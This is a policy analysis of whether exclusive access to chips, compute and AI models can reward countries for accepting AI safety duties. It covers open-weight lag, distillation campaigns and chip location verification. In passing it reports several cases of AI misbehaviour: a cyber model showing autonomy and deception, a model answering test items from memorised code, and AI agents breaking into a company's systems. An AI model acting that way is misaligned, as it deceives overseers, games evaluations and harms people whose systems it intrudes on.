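Smuggling lowers this premium more than you would expect from the number of smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is only about 4% of Stanford HAI's world total but roughly a third of China's compute.

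Chips are also scarce. In January 2026 the United States began considering licences to sell China chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. Exporters must show that these sales do not come at the expense of American buyers, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

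**Rented compute.** A country can use chips it does not possess, because users can "dial in remotely" to a data centre in another country, as the researcher Lennart Heim pointed out in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*. Epoch AI explains that American export controls generally allow Chinese customers to rent chips located outside China, subject to sanctions checks and limits on use.

IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that the compute China accesses remotely will grow from 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews. Its share of China's total compute would rise from about a fifth to about a third. IFP puts China's current total at 4.6 million, but ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts it at about 2.8 million, a figure it describes as accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

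Governments currently choose to leave rented compute open to outsiders. If they changed that policy, access could be a good benefit to link to safety duties. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, note that cloud companies can adjust or end a customer's access. These companies could also classify a customer's computing work to check that it is not training a high-risk model. The company providing access could therefore help verify compliance with the safety duty, much as port inspectors do with oil tankers.

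Most countries already have ordinary access to AI models, so a coalition could threaten to remove it but could hardly offer it as a new benefit. People in nearly 150 countries use AI, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026). In January 2025, OpenAI withheld ChatGPT from only seven UN member states and parts of Ukraine.

A lower price might be a better reward. Dennis and colleagues calculate that, at January 2025 prices, a year of ChatGPT's standard paid subscription would cost at least 20% of average annual income in low-income countries. But about a third of the world's population lacks reliable internet access, and users in other countries could disguise their location to get the discount.

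**Early access to cyber-defence models** is closer to a true club good. In June 2026 the American developer Anthropic gave NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Claude Mythos 5, a model that can find and exploit flaws in software. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, in *Access is Not Safety*, argue that Europe is vulnerable without such access, which gives it a chance to protect critical software. They do not measure the benefit, which depends on finding flaws before attackers do. Some of the benefit also reaches outsiders through repairs to widely used software.

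One member's use of a shared model takes little away from the others, but each new user adds a risk of theft or misuse. A club that offers access to a model therefore has a reason to stay small even if it has plenty of compute.

**Model weights.** A state that holds a model's weights can run the model on its own computers, which would protect the state from several dangers that Abecassis and colleagues associate with foreign AI systems, including data theft and a sudden loss of service. But anyone who has the weights can copy them almost for free, so a single leak could permanently end the exclusivity. Weights are probably the most valuable form of model access for a state that fears dependence, and also the most dangerous for a coalition to share.

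**A share of revenue.** Money is easy to reserve for members, and sharing it creates little direct security risk. Most of it would have to come from American companies, since China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. Governments could tax the companies and pass the money on, but they may be reluctant to, since only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations target for foreign aid in 2023, according to Dennis and colleagues. Like the cash transfers in the ten-country game, revenue sharing also gives paying countries no reason to stay in the coalition.

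### What the duties cost

The premium has to cover only a duty's net cost, which is its full cost minus what the country itself gains from it. In the ten-country game, the full cost was 7 and the net cost was 4. If a security standard cost 7 but saved the country 6 by preventing break-ins, a premium of 1 would be enough.

The ranking below is a judgement based on what each duty requires, not on measured costs.

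| Safety duty | Cost without frontier developers | Cost with frontier developers | Premium needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security standards | Moderate, but largely repaid | High, but partly repaid | Small |
| Incident reporting | Staff time and some embarrassment | The same, plus commercial exposure | Small |
| Testing before release | Low, with few models to test | Delays, and access for testers | Small to moderate |
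| Inspection of data centres | Some loss of control and secrecy | Exposure of commercial and military secrets | Large |
| Limits on development | Low now, but it closes off a future option | Lost growth, revenue and military power | Probably too large to cover |

A modest premium could plausibly pay for the first three duties. Testing has the further advantage that a developer can test a model once on behalf of every country where it will operate, although each major update would need new tests.

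The main drawback of inspections is lost secrecy. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that more than 60 very large AI data centres were running or under construction in July 2026. Their combined capacity equals about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute, and China has only three of the largest 60. Inspectors could therefore cover a substantial amount of compute with a few dozen visits but would miss most of the world's total.

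Developers may also be able to spread one training run across data centres in several places. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey say techniques for this have matured rapidly since 2023, though nobody has demonstrated the newest ones at the scale of the largest frontier models. If they work at that scale, inspectors would have to visit many more sites, and the duty would become more intrusive.

Limits on AI development would be the hardest duty to secure in exchange for exclusive access. The largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in one year, according to the Carnegie Endowment. A strict limit would put much of the return on that investment at risk, and access to chips and models could do little to compensate the United States, which already has both.

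Countries that cannot afford to build frontier AI give up little by promising not to try, but their promises add little to safety in the near term. Abecassis and colleagues project that in 2028 the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the leading cluster of chips $20.6 billion. Mid-sized economies would give up more under a strict limit, since they could no longer build frontier models together, as Abecassis and colleagues propose.

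### How well the environmental models fit

| Common assumption in the models | AI |
|---|---|
| Governments decide what members share | Companies own most of the benefit |
| Countries are identical or fairly similar | One country has about three-quarters of the compute |
| Members all contribute to the shared benefit | One or two countries supply most of it |
| Sharing the benefit creates no separate danger | Access can enable misuse or accidents |

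In Carraro and Siniscalco's model of research cooperation, member governments make their firms share results at a fixed rate. The American government can forbid a company to export a chip, but it may find it harder to make an AI developer offer its model on terms the developer dislikes. Companies also lose revenue when they have to refuse outside customers, which gives them a reason to lobby for exceptions.

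Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. A promise to give a coalition member access to a model may therefore require cooperation from the developer, the owner of its chips and the government that regulates them both.

When countries are unequal, linkage need not bind the one that supplies the models, a problem that does not arise among the identical countries in the ten-country game. Suppose one country already has the models and the other nine would each gain a premium of 5 from using them. If all ten pay for safety, the supplier nets 23. If the supplier exempts itself but makes access conditional on payment, it gets 27, because the other nine still pay, since each gets 25 inside the agreement and would get 24 outside.

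The United States could similarly demand safety duties from its customers while accepting none itself. The loss to safety would be much greater than in the game, where all payments are worth the same, because so many frontier developers are American. Other countries would need something to withhold in return, and a few have it. The Dutch company ASML dominates the supply of the machines that print advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip.

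Dennis and colleagues argue that wider access to AI could help people misuse it, for example to develop biological weapons, and that more competitors at the frontier could put developers under pressure to cut back on safety testing. They also cite models in which sharing technology with a lagging country encourages it to enter a race it would otherwise avoid.

In the ten-country game, let h be the harm that one country's access does to every country, including itself. A newcomer then needs a premium of at least 4 + h, and each existing member gains 3 − h by admitting it. If h is 2, each member still gains 1. If h is more than 3, the members would be safer without the newcomer, even if it carried out its duty in full.

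A coalition can reduce h by keeping the model on the developer's servers, where the developer can restrict what users do, but this does less to control the model's own behaviour. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey report that Mythos 5 behaved alarmingly in cyber tests in July. The UK AI Security Institute said it had never seen risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

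### Why safety research is a poor reward

Withholding safety research may defeat the purpose of the agreement, because an outsider's unsafe model can harm members too. Suppose there are ten countries, and researchers find a free method that makes AI models safer. Each country that uses the method brings a benefit of 1 to every country. If the coalition withholds it from one country that would have used it, that country loses 1 and the other nine lose 9 in total. Access to the method is also worth only 1 to the excluded country, far below the premium of 4 needed to make it join.

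Withholding the method would especially hurt a coalition of three. Each member would lose 7 by keeping it from the seven outsiders, more than its net gain of 2 from the safety agreement.

Rival governments already share some safety information for this reason. The United States gives satellite-tracking data to other countries, including China, to prevent collisions in space. Dennis and colleagues use this example to support sharing technologies that reduce risk. In AI, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI* (2025) came out of a conference where scientists from different parts of the world agreed on priorities for safety research. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) has co-authors from Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment and the Chinese organisation Concordia AI.

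The case for withholding safety research is stronger when the research has commercial value. Abecassis and colleagues argue that high-value industries need to be confident that AI is reliable before they use it widely. A method that made models more reliable could therefore be worth a lot to the country that received it, perhaps enough to make it join. But if the country still refused to join, its models would remain less safe, and coalition members would share the consequences.

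Some safety research is also dangerous to publish. Details of how to defeat a model's safeguards could help attackers before developers have fixed those safeguards. Coalition members would have good reason to restrict such findings, but they should still want to warn any outside developer whose model had the same weakness. General testing methods rarely carry this risk, and free access to them would let outsiders make their models safer even if they never joined.

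## How long does exclusive access stay exclusive when open models and distillation follow?

A country outside an AI coalition can get a good model without stealing it by downloading an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run it. The advantage of access to a restricted model is therefore only what it offers beyond the best open-weight one.

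In the theoretical models of shared research, outsiders get a fixed share of what members know. With open-weight AI models, outsiders eventually get nearly all the capabilities of a restricted model, but after a delay. If open-weight models are four months behind, a model that the coalition starts sharing in January will have lost most of its exclusive value by May. To preserve its members' advantage, the coalition must have something better to offer by then.

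### How far behind are the free models?

Researchers measure how far an open model lags behind closed ones by finding when a closed model first reached the same score. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. A month later nobody had published a better open model, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

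Epoch AI lists its measurements in *Open-weight models*, and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours gives another in *China’s AI runs on American chips*. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have also tested Chinese open models. AISI reported its results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and then published *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

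| Date | Measured by | Open models | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Average of the leaders | General | about 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | about 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Average of the leaders since January | General | 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | about 6 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
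| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber only | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | 80,000 Hours | Best Chinese models | General | 6.5 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | about 3 months |

A Mozilla report from September 2026 also estimated the lag at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

These numbers show no clear trend. Epoch AI's general lag grew by about a month between its two averages, while AISI's cyber lag shrank from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025.

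AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On short tasks that each require a particular skill, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also warns against drawing conclusions about capabilities other than cyber.

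A few weeks later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on the same network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps.

### Why the gap in practice may be larger or smaller

Developers choose which results to publish. On the tests DeepSeek selected, V4 Pro was about as good as closed models released two months earlier. CAISI, which fixed its list of tests in advance and included some non-public ones, put the gap at eight months. Similarly, GLM-5.2 scored 91% on a public set of difficult science questions, close to the 93% of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. But CAISI found that it scored 42% on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, against 80% for Mythos Preview.

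The LessWrong analysis *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a four-month lag on public tests would be seven or eight months. It also mentions that private tests can overstate the gap, because testers often rent open models from hosting companies, which may run them badly. This probably doesn't explain CAISI's eight-month figure, because CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on servers it controlled and first checked that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's own results.

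Another problem is that models may already know the test material. The security company Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. Memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). But Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, so it isn't clear whether such tests favour open or closed models.

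The lag in months can also hide a large difference in quality. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on one index when the best closed model was already at 60, although a closed model had reached 51 just 3.4 months before. Epoch AI compares the average gap it estimated for 2026 to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

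How much a lead over open models matters depends on the use. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that drove Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. A government that wants help with routine programming may therefore gain very little from a newer model, while one that has to find flaws in its software before attackers do may gain a great deal from a lead of even a few weeks.

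Most of these measurements start from a closed model's public release. Developers may have had the same capabilities in private before then, as Raschka notes. A coalition that gave its members access before that release could offer them a longer lead than the table suggests.

### What a month of lead is worth

An illustration can connect the lag to the ten-country game. Suppose that each month of lead is worth 1.25 to a member and that, as before, a country accepts the safety duty only for a premium of at least 4. (Nobody has measured the value of a month, so both numbers are invented.)

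| Lead in months | Premium | Do all ten countries stay? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 15 | Yes |
| 8 | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | 5 | Yes |
| 3.2 | 4 | Just |
| 3 | 3.75 | No |

A four-month lead gives the premium of 5 that kept all ten countries in the coalition in the earlier example. With a three-month lead, each member gets 26.75 by staying and would get 27 by leaving. Current estimates of the lag range from about three to eight months, so whether the coalition holds in this example depends on which estimate is right.

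A lighter duty requires a shorter lead. If incident reporting imposed a net burden of 1, a lead of 0.8 months would offset it, whereas the earlier, heavier duty, which needed a premium of 9, would require 7.2 months. A coalition with a short lead may therefore be able to keep linkage by asking less of its members.

The premium also rises and falls. On Raschka's dates, it would have been about 2.6 on the day Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out and about 3.8 a month later. Countries would be unlikely to leave and rejoin with every release, so the average premium over a year or two probably matters more than its lowest point.

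Exclusive access to the newest models is a poor reward for limiting AI development, because the limits would leave a coalition with fewer new models to offer. If members agreed to halve the pace of progress, each month of lead would bring half as much improvement, and a four-month lead would be worth only 2.5. Outsiders that did not slow down would also shorten the lead. The problem would be smaller if outsiders mostly learned from the members' models, because they would then slow down too.

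### Learning from a rival's model

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on answers or task demonstrations from a strong "teacher" model. Developers in many countries do this, and it is not illegal in itself. The dispute is about companies that train on a competitor's output when the competitor's terms forbid it.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, an investigation published in The Straits Times. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used these to further train an Alibaba model. Reuters found that distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller, cheaper system, but it cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for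 advanced chips.

American companies disclosed much larger efforts in 2026. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). Anthropic later said it had detected campaigns by seven Chinese developers. On 30 September, OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign involving more than 15,000 users, and linked a core group of them to Moonshot, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation.

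The US government went further than the companies. In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI named six firms: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation the core of these firms' development strategy and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

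### How much distillation contributes

The agencies infer how important distillation is from the size and sophistication of the campaigns. These are evidence of how much the companies wanted the data, but not of how much worse their models would have been without it.

Some of the dates in the advisory are also hard to reconcile. The agencies say that DeepSeek drew on a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. They also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Those two models were released only about five weeks apart, so the data could have influenced only the last stage of training, unless Moonshot had earlier access.

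A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disputed this, describing distillation as one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have a stake in the answer. The Shanghai researchers, who had used distillation themselves, warned that relying on it too much could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

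Kimi K3's results fit the view that distillation transfers some skills better than others. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, it scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible explanation. The public versions of American models have safeguards against many dangerous cyber requests, so a model distilled from them may have had few good examples to learn from. But Kimi K3 would show the same weakness if its developer had put less effort into cyber skills.

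None of these accounts estimates how many months distillation takes off the lag. In the illustration, blocking distillation would save the coalition if it lengthened the lead from three months to four, but would make no difference if it added only a few days.

### Attempts to stop it

Anthropic introduced new classifiers (programs that look for suspicious use) and banned tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of a campaign's start. It says early evidence suggests that distillers collected 90% to 99% less data. The three American agencies recommended that developers watch for unusual patterns of use, share information with each other and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altering answers could backfire in a coalition, because a member whose researchers looked suspicious might receive a worse model than it was promised.

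Defences at one company may also just shift distillation to another. The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for their newest models, and people cited in the coverage said that Anthropic's restrictions had driven them to it. IBTimes UK stresses that no public technical evidence confirms this. If it is true, the leading developers face a free-rider problem of their own. Each saves money and annoys fewer customers by having looser checks, but all of them lose part of their lead as a result.

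Other channels are harder to close. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) points to the purchase of third parties' conversations with a model. Every country that joins a coalition would add customers who could sell their conversations. Members could accept a duty to check customers and pursue resellers, which would protect the value of exclusive access but make membership more demanding.

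Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the United States would consider sanctions against firms whose distillation amounted to intellectual-property theft. In talks that month, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. By September, according to Martindale, China was warning of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

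### Would chips preserve the premium?

An open-weight model is free to download but not to run. *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters alone would fill the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 chips. A country with few chips could experiment with such a model but could not offer it to its whole civil service. So even if open models were as good as restricted ones, coalition members with plenty of compute could do more with them.

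For smaller amounts of work, the cost is low. AISI compared pairs of models on cyber tasks that both models solved every time. At advertised prices, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. An outsider can also pay a hosting company abroad to run an open model, much as it can rent chips remotely. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

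Chips therefore protect the premium for countries that want to use AI on a large scale or train their own models. A coalition that offered compute as well as model access would depend less on how far open models lag behind, but it would have to give away some of its scarce compute.

### Capabilities that developers hold back

Developers may refuse to publish their most dangerous capabilities. If they do, exclusive access to those capabilities would last longer as a reward. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic named Papadatos argues that the industry should not release dangerous capabilities openly. The longer lags on cyber tests might seem to show that developers are already withholding them.

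Recent releases suggest that exclusive access may not stay exclusive for long. AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits, and Moonshot then published its weights. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. In Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, it produced complete working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model that Anthropic had kept under restricted access (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Mythos Preview dates from April, so on this one test the advantage lasted about four months.

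Anthropic competes with Z.ai and favours controlled access, so it has an interest in presenting open models as dangerous. But GLM-5.3 is also the strongest open model that Epoch AI and Irregular have tested on cyber tasks. It was still six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's broader measure, which suggests that restricted cyber models keep some exclusive value for longer than the ExploitBench result implies.

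### What if developers stop publishing weights?

Publishing a model's weights makes the model harder to profit from, and some developers already keep certain weights private. Alibaba has published the weights of many models, but Epoch AI lists its Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through the company's own service.

For the premium to recover, though, every leading open developer would have to stop releasing models, because outsiders need only one good free model. If Chinese companies had published nothing in 2026, outsiders could still have turned to the strongest American open model, Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December. Raschka puts it 177 days behind the closed frontier, nearly twice the lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro. In the illustration, the premium would rise from about 3.8 to 7.3. That increase would depend on a handful of Chinese companies that have no reason to help an American-led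 coalition. Weights that are already public would also remain available, so the premium would grow only as closed models moved further ahead of today's free ones.

### The exemption for American open models

American policy has not closed this route either. In August 2026 the Trump administration had new voluntary guidelines for reviewing the safety of frontier models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the guidelines exempted open-weight models from American companies, and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. The Next Web describes a review of certain closed models for cyber risk that reportedly did not cover open ones.

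If the reports are right, a company that keeps its model on its own servers may face a review that a company publishing equally capable weights would not. A coalition has more reason to review the open release, because only the closed developer can still fix its safeguards or cut off a user. It would also be awkward for the United States to ask other countries to accept safety duties in return for model access while American companies could release a close substitute to everyone without review. The problem is limited so far because the best American open model is about six months behind.

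There is a good case for not restricting open models. Anyone who holds a model's weights gains privacy and independence. AISI points out that users can also adapt an open model to a particular task, and that researchers need the weights for some kinds of safety work. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos considers this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

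An open-weight model is itself a public good, and a poor country that could never afford to join the coalition may benefit from it the most. In the ten-country game, a better free model seriously damages cooperation only when it takes the premium below 4. If the lead shrinks from 12 months to 11, all ten countries stay. If it shrinks from four months to three, the coalition falls to three members and the world loses safety worth 161, while each of the seven countries outside gains only 1.25 from the better free model. If the lead was already under 3.2 months, there is no large coalition to lose, so the main argument against publishing the weights is the harm people could do with them.

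## Can access be withdrawn from a member that breaks its safety duties?

The access premium deters members of an AI coalition from neglecting promised tests or inspections only if the other members are able and willing to withdraw access. Most of the models described so far let each country choose only once, so they cannot show how a coalition would deal with a member that cheats later. Studying that requires a model in which the same countries make choices repeatedly.

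Folmer, Mouche and Ragland (1993), in *Interconnected games and international environmental problems*, argued that linking environmental problems to other dealings between the same countries may increase cooperation without cash payments. The theory also draws on research on price-fixing by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston, who showed in 1990 that firms that compete in several markets can collude at least as well as firms that treat each market separately, because rivals can answer a price cut in one market with price cuts in all of them. Limão (2002), in *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies*, applied the same reasoning to governments that make promises about tariffs and pollution taxes.

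### Two promises enforced together

How well a future punishment deters cheating depends on how much weight a government gives to the next period compared with the present one. This weight is called the discount factor, d. If d is 0.5, a benefit of 10 next year counts as 5 today, and a benefit of 10 in two years counts as 2.5. In Limão's model, d also reflects the chance that the countries will still be dealing with each other, so even a patient government has a low d if it expects the agreement to collapse soon.

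Suppose a country that breaks a promise gains G once and loses L in every later period. If its discount factor is d, the future losses are worth L × d/(1 − d) today. The country keeps its promise if this is at least G, which means d ≥ G/(G + L). The numbers below are invented.

| Agreement | One-time gain from breaking it | Loss in each later period | Holds if d is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety alone | 6 | 4 | 0.60 |
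| Access alone | 1 | 5 | 0.17 |
| Both, linked | 7 | 9 | 0.44 |

A country that breaks the safety agreement avoids the burden of its duty for one period, and then the others stop cooperating on safety. A country that breaks the access agreement might resell chips to an outsider and then lose its own supply. When the agreements are linked, a country that breaks either one loses the benefits of both, so it may as well break both. A member about to abandon a limit on training would therefore have little reason not to resell its access too.

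At d = 0.5, the future losses are together worth the same as one period's loss. The safety agreement fails on its own because a violator gains 6 and loses 4. Under the access agreement, a violator's loss exceeds its gain by 4. Linking the two agreements lets this surplus cover the shortfall on safety. The linked pair holds because a member that violates both gains 7 and loses 9. In *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation*, Spagnolo calls the surplus "slack enforcement power".

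At d = 0.4, linkage does harm. A future loss of 9 a period is equivalent to losing only 6 today, which is less than the gain of 7 from breaking both promises, so members break both. Without the link, they would break only the safety promise. They would keep the access agreement because breaking it would gain them 1 and lead to future losses equivalent to 3.3 today.

This is consistent with Limão's first result, that countries can sustain with linkage anything they can sustain without it, because his governments choose how much to promise. At d = 0.4 they could keep the access and either drop the safety duty or reduce it. If the gain from cheating and the later loss both shrink in proportion to the duty, the linked agreement holds at d = 0.4 with any duty up to 70% of the original. Linkage destroys the access agreement only if the coalition insists on the full duty.

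Limão also finds that when two issues are independent, linking them strengthens cooperation on the harder one at the expense of the easier one. If tariffs are easier to enforce than pollution taxes, linkage raises pollution taxes but also tariffs, because a cheater has less to gain when trade is slightly less free. An AI coalition might similarly have to share somewhat less access than it would without linkage. Limão cites a 1992 experiment by Phillips and Mason in which players who met in two markets cooperated more in one and less in the other than when the markets were separate.

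Linkage can improve cooperation on both issues if a country gains less from breaking both promises at once than the sum of what it would gain from breaking each separately. (Limão calls the policies complements in this case and Spagnolo calls the issues substitutes, but they mean much the same thing.) AI may well be the opposite case, since a government that stops observing a limit on training has more use for diverted chips. If a country gained 10 instead of 7 from breaking both promises, the linked agreement would need a d of at least 0.53 and would fail at 0.5. Spagnolo suggests that governments may do better to delegate such issues to separate independent agencies.

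### Would the other members carry out the threat?

Limão's model has only two countries, so when one cheats, the other can stop cooperating on everything without hurting anyone else. In a coalition of ten, the other nine would endanger one another if they stopped testing their own models, so they would probably withdraw only the violator's access. The violator would then lose 5 a period instead of 9, and at d = 0.5 it would do better to cheat. Access alone would have to be worth at least 7 a period to deter cheating, and more if the violator could keep neglecting its duty while the others carried out theirs.

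Members may also forgive too quickly, because both sides usually gain by resuming their dealings after a country has cheated. At d = 0.5, fully suspending both benefits for two periods reduces the violator's payoff by 6.75, slightly less than the 7 it gained by cheating. Suspending them for three periods reduces it by about 7.9. The coalition therefore doesn't need to expel a violator permanently, but a two-period suspension is too short to deter cheating.

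Limão acknowledges that governments might not carry out their threats. He expects this to reduce cooperation both with and without linkage, leaving the comparison between them unchanged. This argument is weaker for AI if withholding chips would hurt the supplier more than enforcing a separate safety agreement would.

### What can the supplier take back?

A coalition can threaten to remove only what it still controls.

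| Benefit | What the supplier can stop | What the violator keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model access | All further use, at once | Finished work and saved answers |
| Rented compute | All further use, at once | Any trained models it has copied elsewhere |
| Chips | New deliveries and technical support | The chips it already has |
| Model weights | Newer versions | A working copy, indefinitely |
| Share of revenue | The next payment | Past payments |
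| Safety research | Future results | Everything it has learned |

The violator loses 9 a period only if the coalition can withdraw all the benefits of access. If it can withdraw only a share r of them, the loss is 4 + 5r. At d = 0.5 the loss must be at least 7, so r must be at least 60%. Hosted access easily meets this condition, but copied weights would fail it unless new versions improved so quickly that the old copy soon lost most of its value.

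Chips fall in between, because they wear out or become obsolete. If each chip is useful for four years and members replace a quarter of their chips every year, a violator cut off from new deliveries loses a quarter of its access in the first year, half in the second, three-quarters in the third and all of it from the fourth. At d = 0.5, these losses are worth 2.3 today, compared with 5 for hosted access. Adding the loss of 4 on safety brings the total to about 6.3, which is not enough to deter cheating. If chips were useful for only two years, the total would be 7.75, and the agreement would hold. Rapid progress in chip design therefore makes chips a better inducement, provided the coalition's suppliers stay ahead of everyone else.

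Even hosted access can provide some benefits that last after it is withdrawn. A government that uses a cyber-defence model to find and repair flaws in its systems keeps those repairs. It still needs the model for new software and new flaws, but it may lose less than the original benefit suggests.

### Can chips report where they are?

Better control over delivered chips would change this calculation, and American lawmakers have concentrated on finding out where the chips are. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a mechanism for tracking the location or checking the inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad. It was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders had approved attaching it to the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill,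 as it has every year for half a century.

Its requirements have become more flexible. An August 2025 version, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), required a mechanism that "permits location verification". In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–0 for a lighter version that did not force companies to install tracking technology or remote shutdown (ZDNet Korea, *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*, 2026). *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, June 2026) lets the Commerce Department accept on-site audits or declarations by trusted companies instead of electronic checks, and gives the department a year to impose the requirement.

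The government's own costs would be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates them at about ten extra employees and $12 million up to 2031. Even so, as of November the Trump administration had not endorsed the act or the two other chip bills in the defence package, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

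Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the leading electronic method for checking where a chip is. A server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with proof of its identity. Nothing travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, too close to be in mainland China.

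A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. A chip that does not reply at all could be in a smuggler's warehouse or under repair, so Huizenga's text allows companies a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism before they must report a failure.

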